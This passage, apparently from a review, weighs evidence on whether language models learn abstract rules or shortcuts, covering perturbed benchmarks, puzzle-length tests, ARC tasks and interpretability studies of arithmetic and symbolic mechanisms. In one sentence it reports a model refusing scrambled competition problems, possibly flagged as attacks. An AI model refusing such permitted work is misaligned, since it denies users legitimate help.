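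If a model using the rule and a model using a shortcut would both answer 95 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, a right answer is no evidence either way. Suppose that on altered questions the rule still works 95 per cent of the time and the shortcut only 10 per cent. Then one right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 9.5, and one wrong answer multiplies the odds in favour of the shortcut by 18. But the alteration may also make the questions harder. If a model using the rule would fail 45 per cent of the time, a wrong answer favours the shortcut by a factor of only 2. Many disputes about these tests are about how often a model using the rule would fail the altered questions.

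### Changing details that shouldn't matter

The simplest way to alter a problem is to change its wording, names or numbers while keeping its structure. If a model solves the new version, it hasn't just memorised the original, although it may still depend on having seen many problems of the same type. If it fails, it may have memorised the original, or the new version may need harder arithmetic.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The team, at Apple, turned 100 problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers and filled in each template 50 times. They also made versions with two more clauses that affect the answer, and versions with a clause that doesn't. These are the scores of four of the 25 models, in per cent:

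| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one arithmetic problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate solution steps from their training data and don't reason logically.

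The drops for new names and numbers are weak support for this. With only 100 original questions, a score of 96 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could be chance. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models with a method that does not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems also tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared in all four other prompt formats tested.

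Długosz and colleagues left out the problems with irrelevant clauses, where the drops in accuracy are much too large to be chance. Subtracting the small kiwis looks like a habit of turning every number into an operation, but school problems rarely mention a number without a reason, so a model may also be guessing that the examiner wants the number used. A careful person might also hesitate over another problem, which gives the prices of loaves and muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. Apple had not released its problems, so Qu and Gomes (2026) wrote their own set for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They traced the failure in Llama-3.3-70B to a single stage of the model's processing.

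Newer models are much less affected by superficial changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems, with increasing amounts of paraphrase, typing errors, odd formatting and irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Flash was unaffected by extra text that made GPT-4o-mini fail. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed names and numbers in several languages and found Gemini 3.0 Flash more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size did not reliably predict robustness, since larger models were less robust in the Gemma family but more robust in the GPT-OSS family.

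The strongest evidence on this point comes from harder problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or alternating the words of two problems, and told the models how to undo each change. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent, while an open model with 7 billion parameters lost 53 per cent. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer. Its safety filters may have wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. The scores alone do not distinguish these refusals from failures of reasoning.

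A published test also becomes less useful over time. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) notes that the GSM-Symbolic problems were public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training cutoff, so the model may have seen them. Newer models' high scores on these problems may therefore come partly from memory.

Vision researchers can remove the details that a shortcut would need. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes a study that Biyu He of New York University and colleagues published in *iScience* in September 2026. They separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of pictured objects, then showed the results to people and to more than 200 neural networks. When only the overall shape could identify an object, the networks did worse than people. This result is more informative than an ordinary failure because it also shows which cue the networks used less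 well than people did.

According to Voss, the study attributes the gap to the structure of the networks rather than to their data or size. But the leading explanation is about the data. In ordinary training images, texture and label go together so reliably that a network can learn texture and largely ignore shape. If so, training on images with misleading textures should narrow the gap, much as training on centre-embedded sentences taught networks the tree rule.

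### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A test can also keep a familiar task but change one of its rules. In base ten, 35 + 46 is 81. In base eight, which has no digits 8 or 9, it is 103. A model that answers 103 when told to use base eight has followed the stated rule instead of the more familiar one. A model that answers 81 may be unable to work in base eight, or it may be able to and still fall back on base ten. To tell these apart, a tester can first have the model count in base eight.

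Golsefid cites a 2024 study by Wu and others in which models solved familiar problems by methods that failed under such changes. Golikov and colleagues found that the newer models in their study had less of this problem. In one rewrite they redefined words, so that "most" meant "least", and all the models handled changes of this kind relatively well.

Leading models still sometimes make this sort of mistake. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models questions that most people find easy. They had one of these models, Claude Fable 5.2, classify the mistakes. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. For example, a model might describe the usual trips for a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, although the boat in the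 question has room for all of them. Such mistakes made up less than 1 per cent of all answers, but many of the questions, such as those that involved counting objects in a picture, had no familiar version.

Golsefid rewrote some problems so that they had no answer and counted a response as fully correct only if it pointed this out. The four models reliably noticed when a problem left out essential information, but when it had an impossible premise, such as someone eating nine of six eggs, they usually calculated an answer anyway. This suggests that they recognised a type of problem and applied its procedure without checking whether the situation made sense. However, a model may also treat an odd premise as a hypothetical that it is meant to accept. The newest of the four models dates from 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

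### Making a problem longer

One test is to give a model longer problems than those in its training data. A general method should still work on them, but memorised solutions won't cover them, so a model that solves them has something more general than a list of solutions. Failure is harder to interpret, because even a model with a sound method has more chances to make a mistake on a longer problem.

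The best-known example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, which tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $N$ disks, one moves the top $N-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the $N-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves therefore satisfies

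$$T(N) = 2\,T(N-1) + 1, \qquad T(N) = 2^N - 1$$

which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Critics suggested that they had run out of room to write the solution, but the researchers replied that the failures happened well within the length limit. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within roughly the first 100 moves with ten. The researchers took this as evidence of a limit on reasoning.

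The same pattern could come from small, random slips. If a model knows the method and makes each move correctly with probability $p$, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

$$p^{\,2^N-1}$$

With $p = 0.99$ this is 73 per cent for five disks, 28 per cent for seven and 8 per cent for eight. Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, so performance collapses within a few disks even though the method hasn't changed. Such a model would also usually make its first mistake within the first hundred moves, however long the solution is. The collapse and the early errors therefore show that the models couldn't carry out the method as reliably as a simple program, but not that they lacked it. Random slips don't explain the finding, noted in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the models wrote much less when the puzzles exceeded what they could solve.

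*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models wrote a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves. For 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, they did so with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that a model that can't list all the moves may still know the method. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the program. Neither listing the moves nor writing the program requires a model to discover the method.

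The comment also objects to treating the number of moves as a measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows almost mechanically from the last, while a puzzle with a short solution may have many plausible wrong moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles in the original experiments had no solution, so every model fails them, whether or not it can reason.

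Golikov and colleagues separated the effect of output length from that of problem difficulty by giving models several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. Open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse on the same last problem when they had to solve others first. Longer outputs can evidently lower accuracy even when the problem requires no extra reasoning steps. The leading commercial models were less affected.

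### Recombining known parts

A model that has learned reusable parts should be able to combine them in new ways. If it succeeds on new combinations, it probably hasn't just memorized whole examples. A failure could mean that the model lacks a part or that it can't combine the parts it has, so a good test also measures the parts separately. In the classic case of failure to combine, small networks handled "jump" and "walk twice" correctly but failed on longer commands containing "jump".

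Many recent behavioural tests of abstraction use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that builds new tasks by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. One task might be to turn everything inside a rectangle green. Replacing "inside the rectangle" with "above the reference object" gives another task with the same action.

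One study generated 1,600 tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids, and tested open models with up to 120 billion parameters. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of the tasks.

If a model either had the rule for a task or didn't, it would get all ten test grids right or none, so a model with 63 per cent accuracy would complete 63 per cent of the tasks. If its errors fell at random, it would complete only $0.63^{10}$, or about 1 per cent. The real figure lies between these, so the models were far more consistent than chance but often lacked a rule they could apply every time. Some failures may be slips, since a single wrong cell makes a grid wrong. In others, the model may have found a rule that fits the three examples but not all the test grids.

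### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also describe the rule it used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models state a rule with each answer on ConceptARC, an ARC-style test whose 480 items focus on simple concepts such as "inside" and "same". The models received each grid as a table of numbers standing for colours, while people saw the grids as pictures. OpenAI's o3 got 76 per cent of the grids right when it could run code, compared with 73 per cent for people.

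The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the idea the item's designers intended. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that worked for an unintended reason, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. In one item, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colour numbers that occurred least often and picked the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. This is a surface heuristic, because the colour numbers are arbitrary and the rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

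The comparison with people is not quite fair. People saw no colour numbers, so they couldn't have used that shortcut. About 19 per cent of their rules for correct answers were also missing or too unclear to classify. A stated rule may differ from the computation behind an answer, although the models' grids matched their rules in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. When the researchers ran the models three times on the same items, only about 55 per cent of items got the same kind of rule each time, so the results describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies.

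When the tasks were shown as pictures, accuracy understated o3's grasp of the concepts rather than overstating it. Only 29 per cent of its grids were right, but 40 per cent of its rules were the intended ones. It often found the right idea and then failed to produce the grid.

### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign that a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out when this is justified. Let an interpretation $f$ mark every possible example as valid or invalid, let $f^{*}$ be the correct interpretation, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

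$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^{*}(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^{*}$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, because no common human misunderstanding would produce those answers. A language model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and then correct answers don't show that it understands. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a "potemkin", after the fake villages.

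In one study's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when the researchers asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they got about 40 per cent of the tasks wrong. When they had to classify examples, they got about 72 per cent right, where guessing gives 50. The paper reports this as an error rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.

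If a model reuses a single rule in different forms, that rule should govern both how it defines a concept and how it uses it. The results from Mancoridis and colleagues suggest that in the models they tested, this was often not the case. But they did not give people the same tasks, and many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a bad one. Rhyme may also be a special case, because models process text as tokens rather than sounds.

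The result also depends on the procedure. In one test, the researchers had each model produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, and later judge it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini in about 2 per cent. In a second test, the models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers, and o3-mini's grade differed from the expected one about a third of the time. Claude 3.5 was among the least consistent models on the first measure and the most consistent on the second, so the two measures can't both be tracking one general level of understanding.

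### Being right every time

All the models in the potemkin study are from 2025 or earlier. Kelly and colleagues' test has more recent results and addresses the same concern, since a model that has a rule should be able to apply it every time. It contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

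$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A question answered correctly five times out of six scores 5/15, or one third. The score for a group is the product of the scores for its four questions. A model that answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six gets 96 per cent of its answers right but scores 33 per cent for the group.

The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on single tries and averaged 86 per cent on the stricter score, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92 per cent. The human volunteers got 91 per cent right. Each answered one question from each group, only once, so there is no human figure for consistency. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the set is not a fair sample of easy questions.

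The pattern of failures is more informative than the score. A model that lacks the ability a group of questions requires should fail several of them. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. Yet different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which people had checked for ambiguity. Some detail of that question evidently caused trouble, although it required the same reasoning as the other three.

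About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting partly hidden objects, so most errors probably arose before the model applied any rule. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 98 to 55 per cent, but its score on vision tasks only from 70 to 67. More reasoning seems to help a model apply rules much more than it helps it interpret images. A model that miscounts a bunch of keys may therefore still have a sound concept of number.

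### Problems without a known answer

Memory can't explain success on a problem whose solution isn't in the training data, but it is hard to find such problems and to know that they are new to the model. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of ARC, uses small interactive games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that, by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 per cent on the standard set-up and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent. With a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent.

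The rise shows that the low scores in March were not a fixed limit of this kind of system. Recall is unlikely to explain it, because a player has to find out how an unfamiliar game works while playing it. But developers can train models on many similar games, so a high score may reflect well-practised ways of exploring small games more than an ability to explore anything new. The same doubt applies to the Adaptive Agent's quick adjustment to new worlds. The gap between one model's scores of 70 and 100 per cent also shows how much the test set-up can affect a score.

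New mathematics is stronger evidence that a model is doing more than recalling. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's critique with later results, including a famous open problem that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved in a single attempt in May 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

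A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. It also can't succeed with text that merely resembles a proof, because OpenAI released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Moshkovitz's remark counts against the idea that the model only filled in a known template. These results rule out the simplest form of the claim that language models repeat what they have read.

When a model proves a theorem, tests of behaviour don't show how it found the proof. It might have worked from a general understanding of the problem, or tried a very large number of combinations of known techniques until one worked. Even a single attempt can contain a long search in the model's written reasoning. One proof is also little evidence of how consistently a model can do such work. The leading models of late 2026 can prove famous conjectures and still misread a picture, so neither fact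 is a good guide to their general abilities.

According to *The Free Press Journal* (October 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model that succeeded could not have recalled the theory, provided that its training data contained no later text and the researchers' prompts gave no hints. But Einstein had already published some of the central ideas by 1911, so the test would measure how well a model can develop existing ideas as well as whether it can come up with new ones.

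Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the model would probably be weaker at everything. A second model, trained on an equally small amount of modern text that leaves out one recent discovery, would help show how much of the failure came from the lack of data.

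## What does evidence from inside the network add?

Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it for a rule instead of inferring one from its answers. For any supposed abstraction, they can ask four questions, each more demanding than the last:

1. Can they read it from the activations?
2. Does changing it change the answer as predicted?
3. Does the model reuse the same component across surface forms?
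4. Does it predict where the model fails? If an internal signal for singular or plural controls the verb, for example, the model should choose the wrong verb when that signal is weak or wrong.

Being able to read information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Ma and Rui could read a coming rhyme at the line break in models that didn't use it there, and the H-probes found tree distances whose causal role remained unclear.

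### Addition by rotation

Studying one small network has given good answers to all four questions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their task used a clock with 113 hours, and the networks learned to add by rotation.

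On the twelve-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which points to 2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them using a rule from trigonometry:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b = 0\times(-0.87) - (-1)\times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The matching rule for the sine gives 0.87, so the two results are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(a+b-c)$. The right answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, which is a narrow margin. With 113 hours, the neighbours would score 0.998.

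The network solves this with several rotations at different speeds, or frequencies. If a second dial turns 150 degrees per hour, 1 and 3 score $-0.87$ on it, while 2 still scores 1. Adding the two dials' scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers used three to eight frequencies.

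Nanda and colleagues found these wave patterns in the weights as well as the activations. They tested the explanation by ablating frequencies instead of neurons. Removing the few important frequencies ruined the answers, while removing the others did little harm, which confirmed that the network adds by rotation. The network uses the same few rotations to add all 12,769 pairs of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

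The circuit also explains errors that we would misinterpret if we tested only the network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's grokking had three phases. The network memorised its training examples, then formed the rotation circuit, and finally removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the circuit's parts appear before errors on new pairs fall sharply, because noise from the memorised answers drowns out the circuit at first. Partway through training, a network can therefore contain the right rule and still get new sums wrong.

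Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a different mechanism. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

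Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic less elegantly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B and three other models, none with extra training in arithmetic, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The problems were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and every number was a single token.

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the network then make the right answer more probable, and only about 200 neurons in each layer matter much. Each neuron responds to a narrow pattern. For example, one is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of those numbers. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to simple patterns like this.

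Many neurons jointly determine the answer. Suppose one group of neurons favours results from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours results from 130 to 160. Only 158 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that it explains most of the models' accuracy on these problems.

Within a limited range, a complete enough set of heuristics gives the same answers as a rule. The clock network also adds up scores from its parts, since each dial alone gives high scores to some wrong answers. It differs from the heuristics in that every dial contributes to every sum, while the neuron for results from 150 to 180 is irrelevant to most sums.

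Damaging one dial should affect problems of all kinds, whereas damaging one heuristic should affect only the problems that fit its pattern. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one heuristic at a time and compared 100 problems that fitted its pattern with 100 that didn't. If they are right, removing the neurons for results from 150 to 180 should make the network worse at 226 − 68 but not at 900 − 100.

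Another test is to use larger numbers. Adding column by column and carrying works for numbers of any length, but a heuristic for results from 150 to 180 doesn't help with results in the millions. The model would need new heuristics for each new range. So the difference between a rule and a set of heuristics is partly a matter of degree, and depends on how many new parts a model needs to handle new cases.

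### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law that researchers hoped it would find. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variance in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should need few examples to learn this, but the transformer's force predictions were poor.

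The researchers also used a program to search for formulas that fitted the model's forces. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues consider this kind of test more informative than a probe, because a probe may recover several different descriptions of a situation without showing which one the model uses. They applied the same idea to the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether sequences leading to the same board got the same label. A transformer already trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 out of 1, and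 one without that earlier training scored 0.71.

The trained models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. That is enough to predict legal moves, which is what the models had learned to do.

The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because they needn't mean that the model applies five laws. If the forces are mostly wrong, a search for a formula will fit the errors, and different errors will lead to different formulas. The test also required information that orbits barely reveal. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass.

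Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two tokens. Even after training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can't compute distances well, let alone forces.

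Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path through the acceleration $\vec a(t)$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that receives only the latest positions has to compute something equivalent to this acceleration, while a model that receives a long history can fit an ellipse to it and follow the curve. Liu and colleagues found representations of force in models given a short history and of ellipses in models given a long one.

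An ellipse is also an abstraction, since it describes a whole orbit with a few numbers. Failing to find Newton's law in a model therefore doesn't show that the model has learned only shortcuts. It may have learned a different rule that was enough for its task.

### Turning words into variables

Algebra uses variables, such as $x$, that can stand for anything. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for something like variables in 13 open models. A prompt might contain "lamp river lamp" and "moon cat moon", followed by "candle door". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "candle". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "door". The real prompts used random tokens, so the models couldn't rely on familiar associations. With two examples, Llama-3.1 70B got 95 per cent right.

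The researchers found three kinds of attention head, which work one after another:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark the last word of each example as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, continue the pattern of As and Bs and predict which comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word that this letter stands for in the unfinished example.

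To test for variables, Yang and colleagues compared "lamp river lamp" with "river lamp lamp". The last "lamp" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. They patched the output of the early heads at this word from one prompt into the other. This pushed the model towards the answer that the other pattern would give, which should not happen if the heads recorded only the word. Removing the heads with the largest effects also quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while with the control sets the researchers had to remove almost all heads to do so.

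The heads' outputs also carry some information about the particular words, so the variables are not completely abstract. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98 per cent accurate on entirely different ones. The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which suggests that a function vector can result from working with variables. They are mostly distinct from the ordinary induction heads that copy text.

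Evidence for reuse across tasks is mixed. The same three stages appeared in puzzles about letter strings and in verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. The letter-string puzzles also relied on many of the same heads as the ABA task, but the verbal analogies often relied on different ones. The models seem to reuse a general method more than a specific set of heads. The GPT-2 models did badly on the ABA task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. This links the heads to success across models, but it doesn't let us predict which problems a capable model will get wrong.

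### When accuracy hides the mechanism

Li and Webb (2026) tested the link to failure more directly in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns. They swapped the average internal signal for A with the one for B and measured what they call the flip rate, which is how often the network gave exactly the answer that the other pattern required.

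In some training sets, certain tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, so a network could learn each token's role instead of the rule. All the networks were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, but the flip rate was 98 per cent when no tokens were tied to a role and fell to almost zero when all of them were. Li and Webb then tested the networks with the roles reversed. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained on fully tied roles failed, as the low flip rate would suggest. With large vocabularies, networks succeeded no matter how many tokens had been tied.

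The flip rate can also be low in a network that generalises. With 100 tokens, two patterns and no tied roles, networks solved new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5 per cent when they first reached high accuracy. The rate rose sharply much later in training, as in grokking. Networks trained on ten patterns instead of two already had a flip rate of 95 per cent when they first reached high accuracy. A low flip rate could mean that a network uses a different method, or that it stores the variable somewhere the researchers didn't change.

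More varied data raised the flip rate, but the architecture mattered little. Even networks without attention reached 100 per cent, though they took about twice as long to learn the task.

### Roles and fillers

In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* described work by the linguist Tom McCoy, who had also helped design the question-formation test. McCoy compared the symbolic structure in language models to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture only from a distance. The report doesn't name the paper, but the author and subject match those of *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026).

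The study starts from a puzzle about word order. If a network simply added its vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it couldn't tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". A solution from 1990, the tensor product representation, gives each word (the "filler") a vector $f_i$ and each position in the structure (the "role") a vector $r_i$. It multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other and adds up the resulting tables:

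$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Let "cats" be $(1,2)$, "dogs" $(3,1)$, the subject role $(1,0)$ and the object role $(0,1)$. If we leave out the verb, the table for "cats chase dogs" has $(1,2)$ as its first column and $(3,1)$ as its second. For "dogs chase cats", the columns swap. The matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure may not be visible in the raw numbers.

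McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on six tasks, including arithmetic, logic, computer code and forming questions. They then replaced the model's activations for the input in every layer with the equation's output. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

They also edited single parts of the model's internal representation of a sentence. In one case, the model was given "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to put into the present tense. They subtracted the representation of "polite" as a description of the object and added the representation of "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if it had been given "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90 per cent of the time.

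McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model combines words and roles systematically by leaving out some word-role pairs when they fitted the equation. If the model stored each pair as a separate unit, the equation would place the words from the missing pairs correctly only by chance, or one time in six, since three words can go into three places in six ways. The equation did much better than this on every task except arithmetic.

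These results concern how the model represents its input, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim to explain how it computes the answer. A model could store "226", "minus" and "68" in symbolic roles and still subtract using a collection of heuristics.

The equation also isn't designed to predict errors, and matching the model's overall accuracy doesn't show that the equation fails on the same questions. In a separate test, McCoy and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct a complex sentence from the activation at its full stop. The network reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer activations, and 96 per cent from the equation's versions. They conclude that the model's symbols are approximate and that the equation tidies them up. This also removes whatever made the original activations unreliable.

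Good internal structure also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may organise their activations this way only for combinations that appeared in training.

### Limits of looking inside

A powerful probe can work out an answer that the network never computed. If the activations encode 9 and 5 separately, a probe with several layers could learn to add them itself, and its success would look like evidence that the network had done so. The network that McCoy and colleagues used to reconstruct sentences has six layers, so its success doesn't show that the language model uses the same information. They acknowledge this, and in the main experiments GPT-OSS itself had to produce the answers. Simple linear probes and control probes on networks with random weights both reduce the problem.

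Interventions can push a network into a state that no input would produce. In the clock network, the average of 12 o'clock and 6 o'clock is the centre of the dial, which doesn't represent any hour. Replacing an activation with its average can therefore make the network fail even if the original signal was unimportant, because later layers may not be able to use the resulting state. Patching in an activation from a real run is safer, but it can still combine signals that don't normally occur together. Li and Webb's flip rate partly guards against this, since a disrupted network would be unlikely to give exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

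Many explanations also cover only part of a computation. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found accounts for 96 per cent of the models' performance by their measure, but they tested it only on problems the models had already got right. The missing 4 per cent could matter most on the problems the models get wrong. Li and Webb's small networks developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule by a different method from the one in large models, so findings from the small networks about the first stage may not hold for the other stages.

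All these methods require access to the weights and a lot of computing power. McCoy and colleagues needed over 3,000 hours of processor time to analyse GPT-OSS-20b alone, and they had to supply the possible roles by hand. For closed models, only the companies that own them can do this work.
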